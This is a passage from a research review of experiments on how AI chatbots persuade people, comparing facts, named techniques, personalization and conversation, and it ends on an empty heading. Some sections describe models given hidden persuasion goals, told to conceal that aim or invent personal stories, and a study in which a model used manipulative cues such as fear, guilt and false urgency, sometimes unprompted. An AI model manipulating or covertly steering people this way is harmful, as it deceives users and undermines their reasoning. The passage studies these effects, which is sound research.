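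Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. The researchers conclude that the facts caused the drop, but every arm used facts, so the experiment can't show this. It does give some reason to think that the label is unimportant, though the label was ambiguous. Nobody told participants that the expert was human. In their comments at the end, 45% clearly thought the expert was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the remaining 34% wrote too little to tell.

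The researchers also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well two models predict the data. Here, the larger model included the label, the tone and all their interactions with each other and with the type of belief, and the smaller one left out all six terms. The figure therefore reflects the combined penalty for six terms that added little, not how certain we can be that the label has no effect.

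A newer experiment found that the label does matter. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4. Both treatment groups got the same model with the same prompt. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, belief fell more when participants thought they were talking with a person, such as a trainee journalist (13.8 points more than in the control group), than when they thought they were talking with an AI (7.9 points more).

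That gap is probably an overestimate. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180. The AI-label group had no equivalent exclusion. People who resist an argument may also be quicker to suspect the person making it, so the exclusion could have removed the participants who changed their minds least. The researchers found that the excluded people had similar initial beliefs to those who stayed, but that is weak evidence of how they responded to the conversation. If none of the 87 had changed their minds at all, the average fall in the human-label group would have been about 9 points instead of 13, and its lead over the AI-label group would have shrunk from nearly 6 points to less than 2.

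Other evidence also suggests that the messenger can matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people in the groups encouraged to see the model as biased rated it as less persuasive. The same fact may therefore persuade less when the listener distrusts its source, so an experiment that removes facts from a trusted chatbot's messages measures only how much facts add to persuasion when the chatbot is trusted.

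### Changing beliefs without new facts

Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, report that a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs without offering any facts or statistics of its own. This should not happen if facts are necessary. The chatbot used street epistemology, a way of talking to people about how they came to believe something and how reliable that method is, without arguing against the belief. It asked people why they believed their conspiracy theory and then whether they had any reservations about it.

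Belief in conspiracy theories fell significantly after the conversation. It also fell when people wrote down their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot, and the differences between these groups were not significant. People who reflected on ordinary beliefs, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism, lost about as much confidence in them.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the researchers compared people's ratings before and after the task, with no group that rated its beliefs twice without reflecting. They also selected people who rated their belief between 6 and 9 out of 10, so regression to the mean could explain part of the fall and why such different tasks produced similar results. Selecting people with some doubts also made the task easier. Reflection had no significant effect on those who cared most about whether their belief was accurate,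 or on those most inclined to see conspiracies in general.

Even if the whole effect is real, it doesn't show that information is irrelevant. A person who is asked for their reservations about a theory has to think of some, and may remember an awkward fact they had been ignoring. In that case information still changes their mind, but it comes from their own memory, so a count of the chatbot's claims would not include it. The result does limit what we can conclude from *Just the Facts*, where a model told to persuade without counterevidence failed. A model designed to ask good questions might do better.

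Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, describes a meta-analysis with results more favourable to facts. In it, direct fact-checking and alternative explanations were among the approaches that could reduce conspiracy beliefs, though only modestly.

Researchers can also keep the facts and remove the conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* compared a debunking dialogue with a static list of information and with an irrelevant conversation. The dialogue's advantage over the list was nearly as large as its advantage over the irrelevant conversation. The list alone therefore reduced belief by only about 1.4 points more than the irrelevant conversation for theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life, and by about 1.0 point more for theories about the killing of Charlie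 Kirk.

Conversation may work better than a list because a chatbot can address a person's specific reasons for believing the theory, which is the explanation Costello and colleagues favour for debunking in general. People may also read a reply to their own message more carefully than they read a list. But Meyer and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Altay and others in which a chatbot that argued for the safety of genetically modified food did no better than a list of the same arguments.

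### What else the instruction removes

The no-facts arms are the best evidence that AI persuasion depends on information, so it matters what their prompts removed. A referee of the election paper looked up the instructions and found that they prohibited rationality, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any persuasion based on reasons, as well as facts. The referee called this "extremely lobotomizing". Another part of the prompt told the model to focus on the candidate's qualifications and policies but avoid specific facts about them, and the referee asked what an unspecific fact would look like. The referee was satisfied after Lin and colleagues revised the paper, and the published supplement includes a sample of what the model wrote in this arm.

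The published comparison is still between a chatbot that can give reasons and one that can't. Arguments count as informational content, so the comparison tests whether that content as a whole matters, but it can't show whether people responded to the facts or to the reasoning that connected them. For example, someone arguing for all-night buses could say that people who work at night need a way to get home, which is a reason but contains no statistics or citations. An arm that allowed this kind of argument and prohibited only specific evidence would separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the reasoning.

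The model also has to replace the facts with something else. Lin and colleagues report that it mostly told stories, as it also tended to do in the conspiracy experiment. What replaces the facts can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose facts add 8 points to a conversation's effect. If the stories that replace them add 3, removing the facts will lower the effect by only 5 points, and the experiment will understate what facts contribute. If the prompt instead makes the model so vague that people get irritated and trust it less, at a loss of 3 points, the effect will fall by 11 points and the experiment will overstate what facts contribute. Without more information about the replies, a reader can't tell which error is larger.

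Vagueness is probably a bigger problem in conversations about conspiracy theories than in conversations about elections. The participant has just typed out the evidence for their theory, and a model that can't offer counterevidence has no good way to respond. It may seem evasive or unable to answer, which a believer could reasonably take as support for the theory. In a conversation about an election, warm generalities about a candidate's vision are normal. This may partly explain why removing facts eliminated the effect in the conspiracy experiment but only reduced it for Poilievre, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

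Some evidence suggests that prohibitions don't by themselves make a chatbot less persuasive. In another arm of the Polish experiment, the researchers told the model not to personalize its arguments and to say things that would appeal to all voters. This had no significant effect on candidate preference. If any awkward restriction made the model less persuasive, this one should have too. But a model that can't personalize can still give reasons, so this restriction is much milder than a ban on facts and doesn't closely match the referee's concern.

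A better test would let the model write its normal reply and then have a second model remove the specific claims, keeping the stance, tone and length as close to the original as possible. Ballot and colleagues used a similar procedure in live conversations to make replies sound human. One instance of Claude wrote the reply, another rewrote it, and two more checked the result before the participant saw it. The rewriting also made the messages less polite, which shows that an edit meant to change one feature can change others. The researchers rewrote the messages in both treatment groups, so the rewriting couldn't explain the difference between the groups. A no-facts experiment could also rewrite the replies in every arm, but remove the claims in only one. People who don't know which arm a reply came from could then rate how evasive it seems and whether it answers what the participant said.

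## Testing named techniques against an information prompt

Removing facts makes a chatbot less persuasive, but that doesn't show that facts work better than the techniques a campaign might use instead. To compare them, researchers can tell some models to concentrate on evidence and others to tell stories, appeal to moral values or listen. In the largest such comparison, part of the 707-issue study that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, the information prompt was more persuasive than every named technique.

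### How the three studies fit together

The paper combines three studies that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Many people took part more than once, so the total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 individuals, judging by their Prolific accounts.

| Study | Participants | Models | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,560 | 13, from a very small open-source model to GPT-4o | Compare models of different sizes |
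| 2 | 27,605 | Two Llama models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | Compare ways of training a model to persuade |
| 3 | 19,812 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | Follow up open questions with leading commercial models |

Most people in Study 1 had two conversations. The first was about one of ten policies from YouGov polls, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. The second was with GPT-4o and covered a policy from a wider set of 697, which Studies 2 and 3 also used. The researchers took part of this set from topics on YouGov's website and had GPT-4o write the rest. They describe the issues as politically balanced, although 49% of the positions in the wider set lean towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives. Control participants chatted with an AI about everyday subjects such as cats, homework or iPhones.

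A computer randomly assigned the model, any extra training in persuasion, and the prompt, so each prompt ran on much the same mix of models and can't have looked better just because stronger models used it. The comparison of prompts leaves out the Llama models that the researchers had fine-tuned on successful conversations, which got no strategy prompt. For the rest, the researchers compared each prompt with the basic one within each set of conversations, adjusted for people's earlier attitudes, and averaged the results, giving more weight to more precise estimates.

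### The prompts and their results

Every model that had to persuade someone was first instructed to greet the person, then start winning support for a particular position without revealing that aim. If the person already agreed, the model had to strengthen that agreement. One of eight strategy prompts followed. All but the basic prompt instructed the model to act as a canvasser who specializes in that strategy, and to keep to it while still responding to what the person said.

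| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | Difference from the basic prompt (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with strong evidence the person probably hasn't seen, cite studies and experts, correct misconceptions, and build a logical case instead of an emotional one | +2.29 |
| "Mega" | Mix the six other named strategies and switch between them freely | +1.37 |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate, combine devices such as metaphor, cost-benefit analysis and appeals to history, and rebut counterarguments | +1.26 |
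| Norms | Show that people in the person's community agree, with local statistics and endorsements where possible | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | Tell emotional, detailed stories about someone's experience and invite the person to share their own | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the person's moral values and present the position as upholding them | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions, reflect the answers back, and offer evidence only after understanding the person's view | −1.53 |
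| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 |

The information prompt's total effect was 10.60 pp, 27% larger than the basic prompt's 8.34 pp. The differences in the table have standard errors of about 0.23 pp, so norms and storytelling are indistinguishable from the basic prompt, while moral reframing and deep canvassing are clearly worse. When the researchers assumed that people who dropped out hadn't changed their minds, the information prompt's lead shrank slightly, to 2.20 pp.

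Even deep canvassing shifted people's views by roughly 7 pp. The gap between the best and worst prompts was 3.8 pp, smaller than the effect they all shared. The choice of model could also matter more than the choice of prompt. In Study 3, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

The information prompt ranked first in three of the four sets of conversations. In the other, the first conversation of Study 1, the debate prompt did slightly better (1.97 pp above the basic prompt, against 1.41 pp for the information prompt), though the difference could easily be chance. Deep canvassing varied more, trailing the basic prompt by about 0.7 pp in two sets and by 3.5 pp in Study 3. Storytelling ranged from 0.75 pp above the basic prompt to 0.80 pp below it.

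Every prompt mixes facts with technique. The norms prompt calls for statistics, the storytelling prompt calls for stories that include facts, and deep canvassing is supposed to end with evidence. The information prompt also calls for analogies and an authoritative manner.

The mega prompt included nearly all of the information prompt's text, yet it did 0.92 percentage points worse. Either the models chose poorly among the strategies, or the other strategies took up space that would have gone to facts. The ranking of prompts also depends on the outcome measured. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the information prompt was the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign.

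### The instruction and the technique

Randomizing a strategy prompt identifies the effect of giving an instruction to a particular model, including everything the model does well, badly or unexpectedly in response. If the resulting messages persuade poorly, the technique may be ineffective, or the model may have used it badly. A trial that randomly told some surgeons to try a new operation would leave the same doubt, since poor results could mean that the operation is no good or that the surgeons don't know how to do it.

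Hackenburg and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their results show psychological strategies were less effective as these models used them, not that the strategies are less effective in general. Such strategies might work less well when an AI uses them, for example if people see it as less empathic than a person. Deep canvassing's poor result has at least three possible explanations, and each would lead to a different conclusion.

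One possible explanation is that the technique doesn't work well on these issues. It comes from door-to-door campaigns, and one of the field experiments the researchers cite used it to reduce prejudice against transgender people. A conversation that helps someone reconsider their feelings about a group of people may do less to change their opinion of nuclear power or council tax.

Another possible explanation is that the models did deep canvassing badly, and the prompts gave them little chance to do it well. The shared opening instructions told every model to say hello and start persuading, but the deep canvassing instructions told it to begin with questions and save the evidence for later. Participants could also leave after two turns without losing pay, so those who left early may have seen questions and very little argument.

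Other techniques had similar problems. The storytelling prompt instructed the model to share authentic experiences and to talk about someone it had recently spoken to online, a person it would have to invent. The consent form had warned participants that they might talk to an AI, so some may have found the stories hard to believe. The norms prompt instructed the model to establish that it belonged to the participant's community, which is an odd claim for a chatbot to make.

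The third explanation is that deep canvassing displaces facts. In Study 3, models made 2.4 fact-checkable claims per conversation under the deep canvassing prompt and 4.3 under the basic one. At the study's average rate of 0.30 pp per claim, the missing claims would account for about 0.6 pp of the 3.5 pp shortfall. Displaced facts therefore seem to explain only a small part of the shortfall, unless the models also left out reasons that can't be fact-checked.

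Researchers could test these explanations separately. Experienced canvassers could read the transcripts without knowing the prompt and rate how well the model had listened. The survey also asked people whether they felt understood. If deep canvassing made people feel more understood but still persuaded them less, poor listening would be an unlikely explanation. To test displacement, an experiment could have the model present the same facts in every arm, with or without a period of listening first.

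### The information prompt on other models

The information prompt's advantage also depends on the model. In Study 3, its lead over all the other prompts combined was 5.0 pp with GPT-4.5, 3.5 pp with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and 1.9 pp with the August 2024 version. The difference from the August 2024 version was clear for GPT-4.5 but borderline for the March 2025 version (p = 0.056).

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tried the same prompt on newer models. In their August 2025 experiment with 12,988 Americans, chatbots argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against a $15 federal minimum wage. Half of the chatbots got the information prompt, and half got a plain instruction to persuade. The researchers measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards.

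On immigration, chatbots with the plain prompt raised that share by 21.0 percentage points relative to a control group, and those with the information prompt raised it by 19.6. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.3 and 13.9. If the 27% advantage from the UK had carried over, the information prompt would have raised the share by about 27 points on immigration and 17 on the minimum wage. Sampling error would not plausibly explain either shortfall. These figures are averages, and the results differed between models.

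| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

Each figure has a standard error of just over 1 point, so only the drop for GPT-4.1 is clearly larger than the sampling error. A second experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, gave each of 6,157 people a chatbot that argued against their existing view. Across the two experiments, Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok and substantially hurts GPT.

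This seriously challenges the claim that the information prompt reliably makes any chatbot more persuasive, but it is less of a challenge to the idea that facts persuade. Newer models may already supply many facts when simply asked to persuade, leaving the information prompt little to add. That can't explain why GPT-4.1 got worse. It may have listed so many studies that its replies were tiring to read, or followed the prompt so literally that it stopped answering what the person said. Counting the claims each model made under each prompt would help show which of these happened.

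The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to the models. Chen and colleagues used two issues, which can easily be unusual, while Hackenburg and colleagues used 707. Chen and colleagues also counted how many people switched sides, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues averaged movement along the whole scale. A prompt that moves many people a short distance could score well on the average but get few of them to switch sides.

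### What models do without a strategy

The audit *Spontaneous Persuasion* helps show which persuasive techniques models use when given a basic prompt. It simulated 6,000 conversations in which five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, talked with an AI playing the user. The opening questions came from posts on Reddit forums for marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the five models, labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques.

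In conversations where nobody had told the models to persuade, 68.9% of their turns contained a logical appeal. The share was 75.9% in the politics conversations. Framing, the second most common technique, appeared in 34.3% of turns. Among 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, only 22.6% contained a logical appeal. The commenters relied more than the models did on negative emotions and the experiences of non-experts. The models departed from their usual pattern in mental health conversations, where 53.1% of their turns contained encouragement.

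When the researchers told the models to persuade, logical appeals rose to 77.4% of turns. Framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7%. This fall may help explain the trouble with deep canvassing, which depends on getting people to reflect. If an instruction to persuade makes models invite reflection less often, a deep canvassing prompt has to counteract that.

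The audit measured what the models wrote but not whether it changed anyone's mind, and simulated users may not behave like real ones. The list of techniques is also broad. All but 3 of the 7,657 turns contained at least one, so an ordinary helpful answer would usually contain one too. Still, the contrast with the human comments is large, which suggests that these models tend to use reasoning even without an information prompt.

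A logical appeal need not contain facts, however. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, models with the basic prompt made only 1.6 to 4.3 fact-checkable claims per conversation on average, so their conversations could contain many reasons but few statistics, dates or findings. The information prompt's 2.29 pp advantage is therefore best understood as the gain from getting a model that already argues its case to give more specific evidence, along with the effect of any other changes the prompt makes.

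### Telling a model to manipulate

A respectable campaign might openly use most of the strategies discussed so far. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested more manipulative ones for Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement.

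Two groups discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In the explicit condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues. In the non-explicit condition, they gave it the goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read a set of cards instead. All three groups received information that favoured one side.

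The researchers counted eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A language model read every AI reply in the policy conversations and marked any cues. The researchers had tested this method on 499 replies, using 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers and additional annotations from experts. They counted a reply as manipulative if it contained at least one cue. By that measure, 30.3% of replies were manipulative in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the non-explicit condition.

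Despite this large difference, the two chatbots did about equally well on policy, with no significant difference between them. Both changed beliefs more than the cards did. On investments, the explicit instruction made the model better at strengthening beliefs people already held, but not at reversing beliefs or getting people to stake their bonus money. On supplements, the explicitly instructed model reversed more beliefs than the non-explicit version. The policy results are the most useful for judging the cues, because the researchers counted cues only for policy.

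Akbulut and colleagues also examined individual cues and found that people changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations don't show which cues work, because a model might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped. The researchers also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without correcting for the number of tests.

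The comparison between the two chatbots is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to them, and it gives no sign that more manipulation means more influence over policy views. It could still have missed a small benefit, because the study recorded only whether each person's belief strengthened or switched sides, not how far it moved. The chatbots also differed in more than the cues, since only one was instructed not to deceive. And if fear persuaded people but took the place of evidence, the two effects could cancel out. Counting the factual claims in the same conversations would help test this.

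### Using fixed texts

Researchers who choose the messages in advance don't have to rely on a model to carry out a technique. Blumenau and Lauderdale did this with human political rhetoric, in an experiment described in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025). In the experiment, 3,317 people each evaluated four pairs of arguments, for a total of 13,268 comparisons. Each pair had one argument for a policy and one against it, and the two used different rhetorical elements, such as an appeal to authority and an appeal to history. Some of the arguments came from speeches in the UK Parliament, and the researchers wrote the others. Hackenburg and colleagues based their debate prompt on this work.

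With fixed texts, readers can check before the experiment that an appeal to authority really is one. But people judged short arguments side by side, which doesn't measure whether a conversation would change their minds. Random assignment also doesn't separate a technique from the rest of the text. If the appeals to authority are longer or more factual than the appeals to history, those differences may explain why one type does better. Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore repeated their analysis, adjusting for seven other features of the arguments, including length, readability, emotional language and fact-based language.

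Some techniques can't be separated from facts even in this way. One argument for a third runway at Heathrow was that the independent Airports Commission had called expansion the most effective option. This is an appeal to authority, but it is also a checkable statement about what the Commission concluded, so removing the fact would also remove the appeal.

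## Testing personalization

A chatbot can also adapt its arguments to the person it is talking to. Much of the worry about AI in elections concerns this ability, because a campaign could give a model data on millions of voters and have it argue differently with each one. Results vary across experiments on how much this increases persuasion, partly because researchers use "personalization" to mean several things.

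### What the chatbot knows about the person

A chatbot arguing for all-night buses could use three kinds of knowledge about the person.

| What the chatbot uses | How it might argue |
|---|---|
| Reasons the person has just given | Someone writes that the buses would run empty, so it replies that last winter's trial carried 1,100 passengers a night |
| Prior attitude | Someone rated the policy 15 out of 100, so it starts with common objections instead of assuming any sympathy |
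| Demographics or personality | Someone is 24 and outgoing, so it talks about getting home safely after a night out |

Tailoring a chatbot's answers to people's reasons changes which facts they hear. A person who expects a bus trial to run empty buses gets the passenger figures, and a person worried about spending gets the cost of the trial. This kind of personalization is partly a matter of content, because a pure technique could be used without changing the facts. Counting claims would miss the difference, since two chatbots might make ten claims each but only one might address the person's objection.

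Demographic targeting can change either a message's content or its technique. A model told that someone is a nurse might use facts about hospital shifts, or it might keep the same facts and write in a more collegial tone. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) uses a classification that separates some of these possibilities. A message can signal that it is meant for the recipient, which doesn't by itself change the argument. It can also give them feedback about themselves or match its content to whatever influences their behaviour.

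### Giving the model personal data

The most precise estimate comes from the 707-issue study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who randomized whether the model received data about the participant. They used three methods:

- **Data in the prompt.** In Study 1, they added the participant's initial attitude score and written explanation to the model's instructions.
- **Fine-tuning.** In Study 2, they trained models on successful conversations, about half of which came with personal data. Besides the attitude and explanation, the data covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the attitude and the importance of the issue.
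- **A personalized reward model.** In Studies 2 and 3, the reward model that chose between candidate replies had the same data in half of the conversations.

In the estimate pooled across methods and studies, personalization added 0.43 pp (95% CI 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 pp, a gain of about 5%. This increase was roughly a fifth of the information prompt's advantage over the basic prompt. The researchers estimated the effect of personalization separately for each combination of study, model type and training method.

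| Models | Number of estimates | Effect of personalization (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training in persuasion | 6 | −0.20 to 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning only | 1 | 0.02 |
| Reward model only | 3 | 0.35 to 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning and reward model | 1 | 0.94 |

None of the 11 estimates exceeds 1 percentage point, but some are imprecise, and the highest upper confidence limit is 2.17 percentage points. The reward model may have used the data better than the other methods, but the estimates overlap too much to be sure.

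These figures measure only the benefit of knowing about someone in advance. The model could answer the reasons participants typed with or without the extra data, so the figures don't measure the benefit of responding to what people say. The same is probably true of the Polish election experiment, where telling the model not to personalize had no significant effect on candidate preference.

Tailoring can only help if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose an argument about safety moves young people by 10 pp and older people by 6 pp, while an argument about cost does the reverse. If the two groups are the same size, either argument moves people by 8 pp on average, and giving each group the right one raises the average to 10 pp. But if the safety argument moves everyone by 10 pp and the cost argument moves everyone by 6 pp, a campaign can use the safety argument for everybody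 and gains nothing from knowing their ages. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small effect as support for theories in which people mostly respond alike. Alternatively, a long conversation may have room for both arguments, so it matters less which one the model would have chosen.

### Conversation against a static message

Researchers can measure the effect of responding to participants by comparing a conversation with a fixed text. In Studies 1 and 3, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message. GPT-4o's message shifted attitudes by 6.1 pp, and GPT-4.5's by 6.9 pp. Conversations were more persuasive than the messages by 2.94 pp for GPT-4o and 3.60 pp for GPT-4.5.

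The advantage could come from responsiveness or from the extra material in a conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. More facts alone probably don't explain the GPT-4o result. In Study 1's second set of conversations, all with GPT-4o, the model made about three fact-checkable claims per conversation. Even if the static message had contained none, three claims at the study's rate of 0.30 pp each would add 0.9 pp. In Study 3, the models averaged about nine claims, so extra facts could account for up to 2.8 of the 3.60 pp under the same generous assumption. These rough calculations leave out reasons that can't be fact-checked and the extra time people spent thinking about the issue.

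A yoked design would separate the effect of responsiveness from the effect of the amount of material. One participant would talk with the chatbot, and another would read the chatbot's side of that conversation, writing down their own thoughts after each reply. Both would see the same facts in the same number of words, but the chatbot would be responding only to the first participant.

The advantage of conversation may not last, either. A month after Study 1, among the people who returned, the GPT-4o conversation still had an effect of 3.17 pp and the static message 3.00 pp. The standard errors were 0.52 and 0.76 pp, so a difference of a percentage point or more is still possible.

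Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation even immediately afterwards. In May 2024 they ran two experiments in which GPT-4 tried to change Americans' views, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on teachers' expression of their political views in class (1,819 people). Besides two control groups, each had four treatments:

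- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's survey answers
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn motivational interview, in which GPT-4 drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

Argyle and colleagues expected the effects to increase in that order. All four treatments changed attitudes, by about 2.5 to 4 pp, but neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. These results may not contradict the UK finding that a conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a static message. With effects of 2.5 to 4 pp, a 50% advantage would be only 1.25 to 2 pp, and the study could easily have missed it because it was designed to detect differences of 2 pp or more.

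The motivational interview is harder to reconcile with the idea that an AI persuades by supplying information, because people changed their views even though GPT-4 offered no new facts or arguments. They may have drawn on facts they already knew, as with the street epistemology chatbot, but this evidence is stronger because Argyle and colleagues had control groups.

### Adverts and debates

Two papers often cited in favour of tailoring measured different things. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports that personalized messages were more influential than non-personalized ones across four studies with 1,788 people. In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone adverts that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as an extravert and an introvert. The more extraverted people were, the more they tended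 to prefer the advert for extraverts. The researchers found similar matches for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. In a repeat with 471 people, the three matches held but were weaker, and telling people that an AI had tailored the adverts made no significant difference.

This shows that a model can write adverts that appeal to different personalities. It doesn't show that the adverts changed anyone's opinion of iPhones, or that a tailored advert works better than a good generic one, because participants chose between two tailored adverts. The second study also had people compare tailored messages, although the later studies used other measures. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a similar study of real political adverts from Facebook, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked people how persuasive each advert was, which also doesn't measure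 whether the advert persuaded them.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured changes of opinion in 900 people who each had a ten-minute debate with either GPT-4 or another person, on topics such as school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Compared with debating a person who had no personal data, debating GPT-4 when it had the data raised the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view by 81.2% (95% CI 26.0 to 160.7%). When GPT-4 did not have the data, the increase was 21.9% and not statistically significant.

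To test personalization, the experiment compared GPT-4 with and without participants' personal data. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did better with the data (p = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. In September 2026 the journal published an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which puts the increase in the odds of higher agreement at 48.7% (95% CI −2.9 to 127.6%, p = 0.07). If a participant had a 50% chance of ending above a given level of agreement without the data, the chance with it would be about 60%, with a range from 49% to 69%. With only 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, the experiment cannot rule out either no benefit or a very large one.

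Later papers still cite these debates as evidence for tailoring. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) contrasts GPT-4's win over human debaters with the studies that found little benefit from microtargeting. But GPT-4 could have won mostly because it was a good debater.

If the data did help, the gain may have come from GPT-4's choice of arguments, since its style was much the same with and without the data. The researchers also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so picking the right argument could matter more than it does in a long conversation.

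### Targeted, mistargeted and generic messages

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages for Americans on four issues. Some participants read a message tailored to one to nine of their own attributes, some read a deliberately mistargeted message tailored to attributes they didn't have, and some read a generic message making the best case GPT-4 could without any personal data.

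| Message | Average persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the person's own attributes | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.12 |

Accurate tailoring is estimated to be 1.71 pp better than wrong tailoring and 1.37 pp worse than the generic message, but neither difference is statistically significant. A study that compares only matched and mismatched messages could therefore find a benefit where a comparison with a generic message would find none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) similarly reports that falsely personalized donation appeals consistently did worst, while accurately personalized ones beat generic ones in the second study but not in the first.

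The results also varied by issue. On sanctions against China, the tailored message moved people by 7.29 pp and the generic one by 11.94 pp. The tailored message also did significantly worse on support for NATO. It did slightly better on digital privacy, but not significantly. The conclusion of a study that tested only one issue could therefore have depended on which issue it chose.

More data about the reader didn't reliably increase persuasion. Each additional attribute was associated with an increase of 0.13 percentage points (p = 0.20), which, even if real, would add only about 1 point between one attribute and nine. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or reduce them to stereotypes that put people off. The best argument for a policy may also depend little on who is reading it.

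Argyle and colleagues examined how tailoring had changed their messages. A computer analysis of the full texts separated the generic messages from the tailored ones, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped. The researchers conclude that the presentation differed while the content stayed largely the same. But a one-sentence summary leaves out most of the facts, so the supporting evidence could still have differed.

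Most of these experiments were far too small to detect an effect of 0.43 percentage points, so their disagreement isn't surprising. Until recently, there were also few studies to pool. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found only one that explicitly used personalization.

### Keeping the evidence the same

An experiment from September 2026 comes closer to separating tailoring from information. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 American investors rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. The researchers used a two-by-two design, varying whether the AI matched its style to the person's personality and whether it connected its arguments to their circumstances and values.

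Every version of the AI had the same company data, was given the person's initial ranking and reasons, and followed the same sequence of arguments. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding demographic and personality targeting to a chatbot that could already respond to what people thought. The researchers also used a language model to check the transcripts and found that the AI covered a similar amount of the evidence with and without each kind of targeting.

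Matching the AI's style to the person had no reliable effect. When the AI mentioned the person's circumstances, the share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% CI 1.23 to 3.38). But mentioning circumstances made no difference to people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely they were to invest in each stock. The gap between the ratings for the AI's top and bottom choices shifted by about 27 points in the AI's favour whether or not the AI mentioned them.

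Whether this experiment counts for or against personalization therefore depends on the choice of outcome. A ranking can change when two stocks are nearly tied, even if the ratings barely move, so the personal details may have changed close decisions. They also seem to have made people reconsider in general, since total movement in the rankings rose by 0.70 places but people ended up only 0.50 places closer to the AI's ranking.

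Even here, tailoring wasn't purely a persuasive technique, because the AI had to link every reply to a fact about the person's life, and such a fact can be a reason to choose one investment over another. Someone close to retirement has less time to recover from a loss, so their age is relevant to which stock they should prefer. Their age is much less relevant to whether their country should support NATO, which may be one reason tailoring helped more with stocks than it has with politics.

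### What a small average can hide

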